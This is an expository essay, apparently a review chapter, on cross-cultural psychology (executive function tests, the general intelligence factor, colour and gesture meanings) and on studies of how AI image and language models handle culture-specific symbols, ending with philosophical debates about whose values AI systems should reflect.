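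Kroupin and colleagues imagine a Himba psychologist who regards herding as a basic test of attention. She takes it to Boston and finds that the children there herd goats poorly. Their scores would improve if she replaced the goats with a video game, but she would still be testing a skill that matters more in Kunene than in Boston. Kroupin and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which mostly unschooled Himba adults did better than schooled Westerners on a less arbitrary test of mental flexibility.

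Psychologists can keep using "executive function" for whatever the standard tests measure and accept that this includes skills particular to some cultures. Or they can reserve the term for abilities that all humans share, but then they would need a new name for the culturally specific skills and new evidence about the universal ones.

In *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, Niebaum (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that the tests also measure something useful within each group. Scores rose with age even among children who had never been to school. Among the schooled Kunene and Bolivian children, higher scores tended to accompany better results in mathematics and reading. After he allowed for years of schooling, 17 of these 18 associations were not negative, though only six were statistically significant. Scores for simply copying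 the tester's hand, which takes little self-control, showed no such link with schoolwork or age. He considers the tests both universal and culturally specific.

In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) accept that the choice they had posed was too sharp. They suggest that performance on the card task is associated with performance in mathematics because both require people to handle arbitrary rules, a skill that schools teach. They disagree more with a letter by Mazzaferro and colleagues, who argued that Western tests do not validly measure executive function elsewhere and that researchers should use tasks suited to each culture. Kroupin and colleagues point out that a Himba child who herds goats today may start school next year, and a school-like task could then help predict how she will cope. This seems right, provided the tester treats the score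 as a forecast about school and not as a measure of her mind in general.

### The general factor

The studies described so far compare how well different groups do on a task. Researchers have also studied whether, within a group, people who do well on one task also do well on others. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, observed early in the twentieth century that they usually do. He attributed this to a general factor, or *g*, which psychologists identify using factor analysis.

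Suppose that a few hundred people take four tests, and that their scores correlate as follows. The figures are invented.

| | Vocabulary | Patterns | Number series | Word recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Patterns | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Number series | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Word recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

A single hidden quantity, called a factor, could produce all the correlations in this table. If vocabulary has a weight of 0.8, patterns 0.7, number series 0.6 and word recall 0.5, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their weights. Vocabulary and patterns, for example, correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and number series and word recall at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Each weight, or loading, is the correlation between a test and the factor. Its square is the share of the test's variation associated with the factor, which is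 64% for vocabulary, 25% for word recall and 43.5% on average across the four tests. The rest of the variation is specific to each test or due to chance.

If vocabulary and word recall had correlated only with each other, and patterns only with number series, the researcher would have needed two unrelated factors. The analysis may also produce two factors that correlate with each other. The researcher can then analyse those factors in the same way as the tests, and this second analysis often produces one factor behind both.

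Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, compiled other researchers' data from non-industrialised countries outside the West. They used only datasets with at least four mental tasks, which left 97 samples from 31 countries. A single factor emerged at once in 71 samples and after a second round of analysis in 23 more, for a total of 94 out of 97. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variation in scores, about as much as in Western samples. The abstract gives a total of 52,340 people, which fits the article's reported average sample size of 539.6. Warne's later account for a test company, RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), gives 50,103.

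None of the three remaining samples clearly lacked a general factor. In one, the result depended on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep, and in the other two, the second round could not be completed. Fradera (2018), in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal*, notes that experts disagree about such rules and that the choice affects the result. Warne and Burningham chose two rules in advance, so they probably did not pick a rule to get the answer they wanted.

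*A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* found the same pattern in a smaller group of 217 Ecuadorian adults. They took 11 tests, and the correlations between all 55 pairs of tests were positive and large.

These results are hard to reconcile with Sternberg's view of the general factor. He suggests that Western schools produce it by training children in many subjects at once, and that it is less likely to appear where children learn one trade, "much as we discovered in Kenya". But Warne and Burningham reanalysed his Kenyan and Tanzanian data, among others, and found a general factor there too, according to passages of their article that Warne annotated on the website Hypothesis (2019). This is compatible with the result about herbs, because the other tests can share a factor even if the herb test is unrelated to it.

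Two articles by Sternberg's group seem to describe the same Kenyan children, but one reports 85 children and the other 86. Factor analysis can't properly be run on the table of correlations in one of the articles. This can happen when a table includes a total score alongside the scores that make it up, or when it contains a misprint. Warne writes that nobody has fully explained the problem with the table.

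Sternberg's suggestion about schooling could still be partly right. Most of the 97 samples consisted of people under 18, many of whom may have attended school. The best test would compare how tasks correlate among schooled and unschooled children from the same villages, such as those in Kunene.

### The dispute over practical intelligence

The herb study was part of Sternberg's larger theory, which holds that success in life depends on analytical, creative and practical abilities, and that conventional tests cover mainly the analytical ones. In a 2003 critique, the American psychologist Linda Gottfredson argued that the evidence did not support a practical intelligence that is separate from the general factor and predicts success in life at least as well as that factor does.

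Sternberg's own data are open to this kind of doubt. In one study, 326 American high-school students took multiple-choice tests and wrote essays designed to measure each of the three abilities. The analysis found three uncorrelated factors, but Sternberg attributes this to the essays. The multiple-choice tests correlated substantially with each other, whichever ability they were meant to measure, and only weakly with the essays. Part of the separation may therefore come from the difference in test format, and essays are also harder to mark consistently.

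In another study, with 3,252 students in the United States, Finland and Spain, a model with three related abilities fitted the scores better than a model with a general factor. But when three factors all correlate positively, a second round of analysis, like the one Warne and Burningham used, can usually trace them to a single underlying factor. The result is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the general factor, but not against a general factor that underlies the three abilities.

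Gottfredson also objected to using popular ideas of intelligence as evidence. In a sentence that Warne quotes on Hypothesis, she says that lay beliefs can suggest hypotheses but cannot support a scientific theory. Warne and Burningham argue that, by the same reasoning, widespread belief in elves would be evidence for elves. The comparison doesn't apply when the question is only which abilities a society values, because people's opinions are the evidence on that question.

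The critics of a separate practical intelligence have the better case, but the Brazilian and Berkeley findings still hold because they don't depend on its existence. They show that people with the necessary skill may fail to use it in an unfamiliar setting, which is consistent with a general factor of intelligence.

### What could produce a general factor

A factor is a pattern in scores. Many psychologists think the pattern is caused by one underlying ability, something like mental power, that every task draws on, but several other explanations fit the same correlations.

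Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, argued in 1916 that a general factor could arise without any general ability. If the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. Because all the tests correlate positively, factor analysis finds a general factor, even though no skill contributes to every test.

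Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help one another to grow. A girl who reads well, for example, learns more words, which help her follow arithmetic problems, and these give her practice in reasoning. Abilities that were unrelated in infancy would then become correlated. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold* gives knowledge of words and concepts a large role, because tests such as pronouncing written words were especially closely related to the general factor among the Ecuadorians. In a society where people learn to read at school, schooling could therefore also strengthen the factor.

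All of these accounts predict positive correlations, so finding such correlations in one more country does little to decide between them. Following the same children over several years would be more useful, because the second account predicts that the correlations develop as abilities begin to support each other.

### Shared variation and unfamiliar tasks

Unschooled people in Liberia and Kunene did poorly on tasks that British five-year-olds find easy, yet scores share a common factor nearly everywhere. These findings are compatible, because a task can be much harder in one society than in another and still correlate with other tasks in both. If every child in Britain learned a trick that added two words to her recall, the British average would rise by two, but the correlation between recall and vocabulary among British children would not change.

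*Executive functions form a single construct and are associated with schooling* (Wray, Kowalski and colleagues, 2020) reports both findings in its title from three low- and middle-income countries. Niebaum's reanalysis is consistent with them, since children who did better on unfamiliar tests also tended to do better at schoolwork.

Both what a society values and what it teaches can affect test scores. In an experiment that Cole and Scribner describe, Deregowski told a story containing eight numbers to schoolboys in a Zambian town and to villagers, who had no clocks. The villagers remembered fewer of the four numbers that concerned time, but did as well as the schoolboys on three of the other four. A tester who had asked only about times would have concluded that the villagers had poor memories.

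The method used to find the general factor also tends to miss the tasks on which unfamiliarity has the greatest effect. It depends on how people's scores on different tasks vary together, so a task on which nearly everyone in a group gets the same score adds little or nothing to the factor. The third card sort among the Kpelle is close to being such a task.

Fradera adds that the general factors found in two societies need not be the same. The factor might depend on reading in one society and on something children learn at home in the other. Warne thinks his results make it possible in principle to build tests that work well in many cultures, according to Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence*. But he and Burningham state that their study does not show which societies have more general ability. Before comparing averages, a researcher would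 have to show that each item works the same way in both places. The word lists in Britain and Kunene would probably fail that requirement if British children had learned to rehearse a list and Kunene children had not.

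## Studies of how symbols vary between societies and how AI systems read them

Psychologists who take a test to a new society have to ask whether people there understand the task in the same way. The meaning of gestures, colours and other symbols depends entirely on how people understand them, so a gesture that nobody recognises has no meaning.

### The wink and the twitch

Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, explained this with an example from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is secretly signalling to a friend. The two movements would look the same on film. The second boy is winking because he moves his eyelid on purpose to tell his friend something without others noticing, and because he and his friend share a code in which that movement is a signal. Without the code, closing his eye on purpose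 would not be a wink.

A third boy makes fun of the wink by copying it clumsily, and he may practise first at home in front of a mirror. His eyelid moves as before, but he is rehearsing at home and ridiculing someone when he performs. Ryle called "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" a thin description. A thick description would say that the boy is practising a parody of his friend's wink. Geertz thought anthropologists' main work was to write thick descriptions, which nobody can do without knowing the code.

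A story Geertz heard in Morocco in 1968 shows what can happen when people apply different codes to the same act. In 1912, Berber robbers killed two guests of a Jewish trader named Cohen and took his goods. A traditional trading pact entitled him to four or five times the value of the goods. Cohen and an allied sheikh seized the flock of the robbers' tribe, and after long talks the tribe agreed to give him 500 sheep. Cohen and both groups of Berbers considered the sheep proper compensation. The French, who had officially abolished the pact, did not believe his account. They accused him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep.

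Ryle's example shows that describing a symbolic act properly requires knowing a code. It doesn't show how much codes differ, since the argument would hold even if everyone used the same one. Susen (2024), in *The Interpretation of Cultures: Geertz Is Still in Town*, writes that the question is whether human differences outweigh the constants humans share, not whether such constants exist. Researchers can look for an answer by asking people in many countries what the same sign means.

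### Feelings about words and colours

In the 1950s the American psychologist Charles Osgood asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as good and bad, strong and weak, or fast and slow. Factor analysis of the ratings produced three main dimensions, which he called evaluation, potency and activity. A thunderstorm, for example, might score low on evaluation but high on potency and activity. He and his colleagues later found similar dimensions in many other languages.

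These ratings measure how people feel about something, but not what it stands for. If Christians rated a cross as good and strong, and Muslims rated a crescent the same way, a researcher who saw only the ratings could not tell the two symbols apart.

In *Universal Patterns in Color-Emotion Associations*, Jonauskaite, Abu-Akel and colleagues (2020) tested whether cultures associate similar feelings with colours, citing a 1973 study by Adams and Osgood as earlier evidence that they do. The 4,598 participants came from 30 nations and answered online in 22 languages. Each saw 12 colour words, one at a time, above a wheel of 20 emotions, and marked any emotions that went with the colour.

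For each nation, the researchers estimated how often people chose each of the 240 pairs of colour and emotion. They correlated this pattern with the average pattern of the other 29 nations. The mean correlation was 0.88, ranging from 0.68 for Egypt to 0.94 for Spain. When they compared nations two at a time, the correlations averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.50 (the Netherlands and Azerbaijan) to 0.95 (Switzerland and France). The most common associations overall included black with sadness, yellow with joy, and red with both love and anger.

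Some associations were local. Chinese participants associated white with sadness as well as relief, and Greeks associated purple with sadness, probably because mourners commonly wear white in China and occasionally wear dark purple in Greece. Egyptians, unlike the others, did not associate yellow with joy.

The researchers also trained a program to predict a participant's nation from the 240 ratings alone. It was right for 34.4% of participants, whereas always choosing the largest national group would have been right for about 10%. It correctly identified 81% of Nigerians but only 7% of Spaniards, whose national pattern was the closest to the global one. Nations tended to have similar patterns if their languages were related and, to a lesser extent, if they were geographically close.

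A correlation of 0.88 is high, but it doesn't rule out the differences most likely to cause offence. It is calculated across all 240 pairs, including many that few people choose anywhere, and agreement on those raises the correlation. The association between white and mourning affects only a few pairs, but it could matter more than all the others to a florist decorating a traditional Chinese wedding.

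The participants were also volunteers with internet access, many of whom the researchers reached through universities and personal contacts. They may have seen many of the same films and websites, which could account for some of the agreement. Using colour words instead of actual colours is less of a worry, because *The stability of colour-emotion associations across colour presentation modes and experimental settings* compared Arabic colour words with colour patches and found correlations of at least 0.92 between their patterns of emotion associations.

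### Invented words and shapes

Most words, like other symbols, have their meanings only by convention, but some sounds suggest a meaning even to people who share no convention about them.

In *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022) played two invented words, *bouba* and *kiki*, to 917 speakers of 25 languages from nine language families. After each word, participants chose between a rounded shape and a spiky one. The researchers counted a match only if someone chose the rounded shape for *bouba* and the spiky shape for *kiki*. They estimated that 72% of people across languages would do so (95% credible interval 56% to 82%).

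By chance, 25% of participants would match both words if they guessed separately for each, and 50% would if they guessed once and then chose the other shape for the second word. The researchers used the stricter 50% threshold, and speakers of 17 of the 25 languages were reliably above it. The raw rates ranged from 100% among 21 Swedish speakers to 36% among 33 Romanian speakers. Mandarin and Turkish speakers were also below 50%, but the samples were too small to show that speakers of these three languages lack the effect.

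Reading could explain part of the result, because the letters in "bouba" look rounder than those in "kiki". Matches were more common among speakers of languages that use the Roman alphabet (75%) than among others (63%), though this difference was uncertain. Reading can't explain all of it, since an earlier study found the effect among Himba speakers in Namibia who could not read. Other researchers found no effect among Syuba speakers in Nepal or Hunjara speakers in Papua New Guinea, perhaps because the invented words contained sounds or sound combinations that their languages do not use.

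Even when people match the same words to the same shapes, they may rely on different features of the shapes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2016) varied the number, depth and sharpness of the bumps around a circle in *When “Bouba” equals “Kiki”*. Participants in the United States and Taiwan gave similar weight to the number of bumps, but the Americans gave more weight to depth and the Taiwanese more to sharpness.

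In *The influence of iconicity and autistic traits on novel word learning*, people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States learned invented names for pictures. They recognised names that suited the shapes slightly better than names that did not, by 0.18 to 0.31 standard deviations.

We learn less about symbols from these experiments than from the colour study, because *bouba* does not stand for anything by convention. The experiments suggest that people share some intuitions that could help them invent words, but someone unfamiliar with crossed fingers could not use a similar intuition to work out that they mean good luck. About 80% of the participants in the 25-language study also spoke English, so the study is weaker evidence about people with little exposure to other languages.

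### Knowing, choosing and respecting a meaning

Handling symbols well takes several abilities, and an AI system can be good at one and bad at another. One is knowledge of a symbol's meanings, which is the ability to give them correctly when someone asks. For example, a system with this knowledge can explain that white is common at weddings in Western countries and at funerals in China.

Choosing the right meaning means applying this knowledge without being asked. A system might correctly explain what white symbolises in different cultures, but still suggest white drapes and flowers to a couple planning a traditional Chinese wedding because most wedding pictures have them.

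Respecting what a symbol stands for means treating it in a way that the people who care about it could accept. Knowing a symbol's meaning and choosing it deliberately is not enough, since someone can use a gesture because they know it is insulting. Whether an AI system respects a symbol in this sense depends on what it produces, not on whether it feels anything.

### Offensive gestures

In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. Most came from sources such as travel advice, workplace etiquette guides and anthropological studies. These sources seldom include places where a gesture is harmless, so the researchers also asked two language models where gestures that offend Americans might be acceptable. The models were often wrong, but their suggestions gave the raters more countries to check.

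About five people from a pool of 268 raters in 51 countries rated each pair. They labelled the gesture hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive, or said they were unsure, and explained what it meant and where to avoid it. The researchers asked whether other people could take offence, not whether the raters themselves did. All five raters called the OK sign hateful in Turkey, where it can be a homophobic insult.

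A gesture counted as offensive if at least three raters gave it any of the three negative labels, or if even one called it hateful. The raters came from the same region as the country in question, but not necessarily from the country itself, so one person from a neighbouring country could decide the label. This rule makes sense for a test of caution, but the labels don't measure how many people in a country would find the gesture offensive.

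The researchers gave AI systems two tests. In the first, they named or showed a gesture and a country, then checked whether an image generator refused to draw the gesture and whether the other models labeled it correctly. In the second, they described only a purpose, such as wishing someone luck in Vietnam. They did this for ten gestures that have a harmless meaning in the United States. A system failed if it drew, suggested or approved the American gesture for a country where it is offensive. The table gives results for four of the systems.

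| System | Offensive gestures refused or flagged | Harmless gestures accepted | Failures when given only a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (draws images) | 10.7% | 93–99% | 84.1% |
| Imagen 3 (draws images) | 47.7% | 70% | 60.5% |
| Gemma-2b (text only) | 99% | 1% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o (reads images) | 87% | 42% | 82.8% |

The first column means little without the second, because a model can score high on it by flagging almost everything, as Gemma-2b did when it flagged 99% of the offensive gestures. At GPT-4o's rates, 100 offensive and 100 harmless gestures would produce 87 correct warnings and 58 false ones, so 40% of its warnings would be wrong.

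Labelling a named gesture mainly tests knowledge, while finding a gesture for a purpose tests the ability to choose one. Models that did well on one task did not always do well on the other. Llama-3.1-8B had the best balance among the text-only models when labelling gestures, but it also suggested offensive gestures the most often of that group, in 69% of cases. Gemma-2b could hardly tell offensive gestures from harmless ones, yet it suggested offensive ones least often. A model can get a low rate by rarely suggesting any recognisable gesture, so a low rate does not show that it made good choices.

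Adding a scene, such as a women's community gathering, lowered DALL-E 3's refusal rate for offensive gestures from 10.7% to 4.5%. The added context made GPT-4o and other models that read images more likely to flag both offensive and inoffensive gestures.

Yerukola and colleagues conclude that all the models favour American meanings, and the results for the image generators fit this well. DALL-E 3 refused 27–41% of requests for gestures that offend in the United States, but only 8–16% of requests for gestures that offend only elsewhere.

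GPT-4o's results fit an American default less well. For gestures that are harmless in the United States but offensive in another country, it was right about the other country 86.7% of the time and about the United States only 30% of the time. It evidently flagged too many gestures as offensive, whatever the country. The high failure rates when the prompt gave only a gesture's purpose are better evidence of an American default. But British people also cross their fingers for luck, and all the example prompts are in English, so some of the default may come from the English language rather than from the United States.

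The systems in the study date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may do better, but the difference between labelling a gesture and choosing one will still matter when researchers test them.

### From a prompt to a viewer in Vietnam

If a travel company asks an image generator for a picture of someone in Vietnam wishing a friend luck with a hand gesture, the generator may draw a smiling man in Hanoi with his fingers crossed. It learned to draw from captioned pictures, and in English captions a hand gesture for luck is probably crossed fingers more often than anything else. The word "Vietnam" may change the street, the clothes and the face without changing the gesture.

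A filter that checks requests for offensive content will probably let this one through, because wishing someone luck is harmless. The company could use a second model to check the finished picture, but in the gesture study, GPT-4o approved the American gesture in 82.8% of the cases where it was offensive.

The company then puts the picture on a poster. In parts of Vietnam, crossed fingers can be deeply offensive to women, so a woman there may take the poster as an insult. Her nephew, who has watched a lot of American films, may understand that the man is wishing someone luck. In Geertz's terms, both could give the same thin description of the picture, but their thick descriptions would differ.

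The generator might have done better to draw no hand gesture, since people can also wish each other luck in words or with a gift. Passing the test doesn't show that a generator made a good choice, because Yerukola and colleagues check only whether the picture contains the American gesture. A generator that drew a meaningless gesture would also pass.

### Metaphors for death and freedom

Language models also use symbols when they write, for example in the morals of stories and in metaphors. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five concepts: time, death, success, family and freedom. They told the model to avoid clichés, and either asked for a metaphor from the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil or named no country. They collected 20 answers for each combination, for a total of 600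 metaphors, all in English.

A second model turned each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. The researchers could then measure the distance between any two metaphors, with 0 meaning identical.

The answers for death in India were the most repetitive, with an average distance of 0.066. In 17 of the 20, a clay pot breaks and the air inside it rejoins the sky, an image from the Hindu philosophical school Advaita Vedanta. Most of the answers for death in China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an image from an old Chinese idiom. The answers for success in India were much more varied (0.221), and their images included stepwells, hand-woven cloth and musical training.

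To test whether the model defaulted to American answers, the researchers took its answers when no country was named and measured whether they were closer to the American answers or to those of another country. They did this for five concepts and four other countries, making 20 comparisons. The model's answers were significantly closer to the American ones in six comparisons, closer to the other country's in two, and about equally close to both in the other twelve. In the five statistically strongest results, the answers were all closer to the American ones, and three of those results concerned death.

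This is evidence of an American default on some concepts but not others. The repeated pot and leaf may explain part of the result for death, because they could put the Indian and Chinese answers far from everything else. They would not explain the result for Brazil, where the answers for death were more varied. Every answer was in English, so the same test in Hindi or Portuguese might produce a different default.

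Chang and colleagues suggest that the model often behaves like a translator, putting one dominant way of thinking into local expressions. The clay pot is poor evidence for this, because the idea behind it is Indian. A stronger criticism is that the model used one Indian image of death again and again, although India also has many Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, and many Hindus who follow other schools.

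A user who asks for one metaphor would not notice the repetition, but a teacher whose whole class used the model would. The study measures how varied the model's choices are and, to some extent, what the model knows. It can't show whether those choices are good, because the researchers did not ask people from the five countries to judge them.

### Pictures of weddings and gods

In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) tested six image generators, most of them older than those in the gesture study, on 200 concepts such as food, weddings and God. They used ten languages and varied how the prompt indicated the culture. For example, they could translate a whole wedding prompt into Hindi, translate only the word "wedding", or ask in English for an Indian wedding. They also added nonsense in another language's script to the end of an English prompt to see whether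 the characters alone would change the picture.

Human raters judged 1,728 of the pictures, which were generated from prompts written in Russian, Chinese, Spanish or German, or from prompts naming one of those nationalities. The raters chose which culture each set of pictures came from, with the United States as a fifth option. The majority choice matched the intended culture 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, so these generators responded to cultural cues.

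But raters can recognise a picture's country because the picture is a stereotype. If a generator put onion domes behind every Russian wedding, raters would recognise the country, but a couple from Novosibirsk might see nothing of their own wedding in the pictures. The test measures whether a generator can produce some signs of a country, but not whether those signs suit the occasion.

The researchers also found that the more non-English text a prompt contained, the less reliably the picture showed what the prompt described. Someone who asks in Hindi for a picture of a wedding may therefore get a less accurate one than someone who asks in English for a picture of an Indian wedding.

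### Why refusal is a poor measure of respect

None of these studies measures respect directly. The closest measure is how often an image generator refuses to draw an offensive gesture, but not everyone who asks for such a picture wants to display it publicly. A teacher preparing students for a year in Turkey might want a drawing of the OK sign with a warning beneath it, and under this measure, drawing it for her would count as a failure.

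The purpose of a request matters for the same reason it did with the boys in Ryle's example. A drawing of a rude gesture may insult someone, warn a traveller or mock a rude politician. A filter that checks only for the gesture uses a thin description of the request, so it will either block the warning and the satire or let the insult through.

To test whether an AI system treats a symbol with respect, researchers would need to give the system a purpose for using it and show the result to people to whom the symbol matters. Those people may disagree, as the woman and her nephew did about the poster. Researchers would also need to report who objected and why, because an average score could hide, for example, that most of the objections came from women.

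## Philosophical arguments about which cultures' values an AI system should reflect

Suppose a woman in Hyderabad asks an AI system whether she should marry a colleague even though her parents object to his religion. Many of her neighbours might tell her to wait for her parents' blessing, while many people in Stockholm might say the choice is hers alone. A survey can't determine which answer the system should give.

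*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that an AI system can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because those choices show only what people believe and do, and people can be mistaken about what is right. A developer who lets a system learn values from examples still has to choose the examples, and decide whether to leave out the conduct of people who are plainly cruel.

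Moral disagreement between societies does not show that each is right by its own standard, or that an AI system should give each society its own answer. Societies have also disagreed about what causes cholera, and some of them were wrong. Even if each society were right by its own standard, a developer would need a further reason to defer to it, such as a rule that outsiders should not interfere. The British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that people who offer this rule mean it to hold for everyone, although they also say that no moral rule can.

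Agreement on a value doesn't settle whether an AI system should reflect it. Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted many serious injustices, and he warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present.

### Relativism, universalism and pluralism

A moral relativist holds that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of some society. The best argument for this view is that many moral disagreements have no agreed test. If two engineers disagree about how much weight a beam can bear, they can load it and see. The pharmacist's mother and a friend in Stockholm could agree on every fact about the couple and still disagree about what a daughter owes her parents. Relativists say this is because there is no further fact to discover.

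Relativism helps the pharmacist less than it seems to, because she belongs to a city, a religion, a profession and a generation, and their standards may differ. It also makes reformers wrong by definition. The first people to oppose child marriage in a society that accepted it would have been mistaken until enough of their neighbours agreed with them.

Universalists hold that some moral standards apply to everyone, whether or not their society accepts them. Their best argument is that people can hardly avoid relying on such standards. Someone who says that slavery was wrong usually means that it was wrong even where most free people approved of it. Universalism allows customs to differ, since respect for parents might mean a phone call in one place and a formal visit from an uncle in another. But principles broad enough to apply everywhere often conflict in the cases people ask about. For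 example, respect for parents and respect for an adult's choices are both plausible universal principles, but the pharmacist can't fully satisfy both.

Isaiah Berlin, a British historian of ideas, thought such conflicts were a permanent part of life. He held that there are many genuine values, that they can conflict, and that no common scale ranks them, a view philosophers call value pluralism. He distinguished this from relativism, which he compared to one person preferring coffee and another champagne. A pluralist thinks that even a stranger who would choose differently can see why loyalty to parents is worth having. The best argument for pluralism is that people often regret what they gave up even when they would make the same choice again. This is easier to explain if what they gained did not replace the value of what they lost. If Berlin was right, an AI system would mislead the pharmacist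 by telling her that she could make either choice without loss.

The American philosopher David Wong defends a version closer to relativism, but with limits. He argues that no single morality is the true one, but that every morality has functions, such as making cooperation possible and guiding people towards worthwhile lives. Human nature limits which moralities can serve these functions. People must also be able to justify a morality to those who live under it without relying on falsehoods. A morality centred on family duty and one centred on individual rights could both meet these conditions, but one that gave fathers authority based on the false claim that women cannot reason would not.

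Wong's version seems the most useful to a developer, because it allows more than one acceptable answer without accepting every answer a society might give. But someone still has to set the limits, and people disagree about those too.

### Choosing principles without moral agreement

Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than trying to settle which moral theory is true. He argues that even if someone found the true theory, they probably could not convince everyone else of it by evidence and reasoning, and that building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. He discusses three ways to find fair principles.

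People can reach an overlapping consensus, in which they accept the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate for such principles is human rights, which writers have defended from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights allows adults to marry regardless of race, nationality or religion, and requires the free consent of both spouses. An AI system that followed it would not help the pharmacist's parents force her to marry someone else.

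But a right to marry doesn't settle whether she should marry now. A friend could respect her right and still advise her to wait a year. This right also has less support than, say, a ban on torture. Saudi Arabia abstained when the United Nations adopted the declaration in 1948, partly because of the article on marriage. Gabriel argues that, in general, rights against being harmed have wide support but give little guidance, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. He adds that human rights mainly concern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear how they apply to an AI system.

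Existing codes of AI ethics might provide another consensus. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 documents, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words meant and whom they applied to. For example, everyone might agree that advice to the pharmacist should be fair but disagree about whether it has to be fair to her parents.

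The American philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Someone choosing rules for the AI system this way would not know whether she would be the daughter, the mother or the fiancé. She would probably want the system to be honest about the risks and to refuse to help anyone make threats.

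Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil of ignorance would want AI to be safe, would probably value human control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most. In a family, it isn't always clear whether the worst-off person is, for example, a daughter with no income of her own or the elderly father who depends on her.

The method may also favour one side from the start. Gabriel assumes that people behind the veil would still know they had their own aspirations and lives to lead. Someone who thinks a daughter's life belongs partly to her family could object that this assumption already treats her as a separate individual.

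**Social choice.** A developer could also combine people's views by a rule, but the rule may fail to produce an answer. Suppose that the pharmacist can marry now, wait and try to persuade her parents, or give up the match, and that the public divides into three equal groups:

- One group prefers marrying to waiting, and waiting to giving up.
- Another prefers waiting to giving up, and giving up to marrying.
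- The last prefers giving up to marrying, and marrying to waiting, because it thinks a long quarrel is the worst outcome.

Two thirds then prefer marrying to waiting, two thirds prefer waiting to giving up, and two thirds prefer giving up to marrying. Whichever answer the system gave, a majority would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

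People could rate the replies instead of ranking them, but the developer would then have to decide how much inequality to accept. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of formulas that range from using the average rating to using only the lowest. Suppose one reply tells the pharmacist to obey her parents, and 70 out of 100 people rate it 9 out of 10 while the other 30 rate it 1. A second reply sets out both sides, and everyone rates it 6. The first reply has the higher average, 6.6 to 6, but the second has the higher minimum, 6 to 1. Both calculations assume that one person's 9 means the same as another's. They also put loyalty and freedom on one scale, which Berlin denied was possible.

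Another question is whose ratings should count. Gabriel warns that people have preferences about how others live, and a system that automatically counted those preferences could restrict other people's freedom. The pharmacist's neighbours may have strong views about her marriage, but it isn't obvious that they should have a say in the advice she receives.

People could instead vote on principles for the system after discussing them, as some public panels have done. This seems more promising, because people who will never agree about the marriage might agree that the system should explain the likely consequences and leave the decision to her. Gabriel also thinks voting can make principles legitimate, since the people who live under them have endorsed them.

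It leaves open who should take part. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system can meet its formal goal and be open to inspection, yet serve one group to the detriment of another. He would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks. The parents don't use the system, but its advice affects them. The company that runs it has interests too, such as keeping the daughter as a customer. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, that institutions have to keep managing it, and that affected people must be able to contest how they do.

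### Decolonial and Indigenous arguments

A consensus can also look universal because the people who would object took no part in forming it. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) argue in *Decolonial AI* that supposedly universal ethics often generalises the views of dominant groups. They use the term "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They also distinguish metropoles, the centres of power that set standards, from the peripheries subject to those standards, and they count technology companies among the metropoles.

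They support this partly with the review of AI ethics codes that Gabriel discusses, which found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. They also note that India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because it did not seem to represent their interests.

This is good evidence that nobody has yet established a worldwide consensus on AI ethics, and Gabriel himself says that talk of one may be premature. The same evidence doesn't show that the principles in the codes are wrong, since a principle can begin in a powerful country and still be sound.

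Mohamed and colleagues describe three views of what it means to decolonise knowledge, and each would lead to different advice for the pharmacist. People who want to stop imitating the West might base the advice on Indian moral traditions. Those who want to add neglected knowledge might keep the usual counselling advice but also consult local mediators. Those who want to examine knowledge from the perspective of marginalised people would ask whose needs the advice serves and who has no say in it, which might lead them to consider the daughter again.

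Mohamed and colleagues also recommend "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre learn from those at the periphery. In one of their examples, users exposed the failings of a system that scored comments for toxicity, and its developers documented improvements in later versions. Mohamed and colleagues warn against dividing the world into "the West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed.

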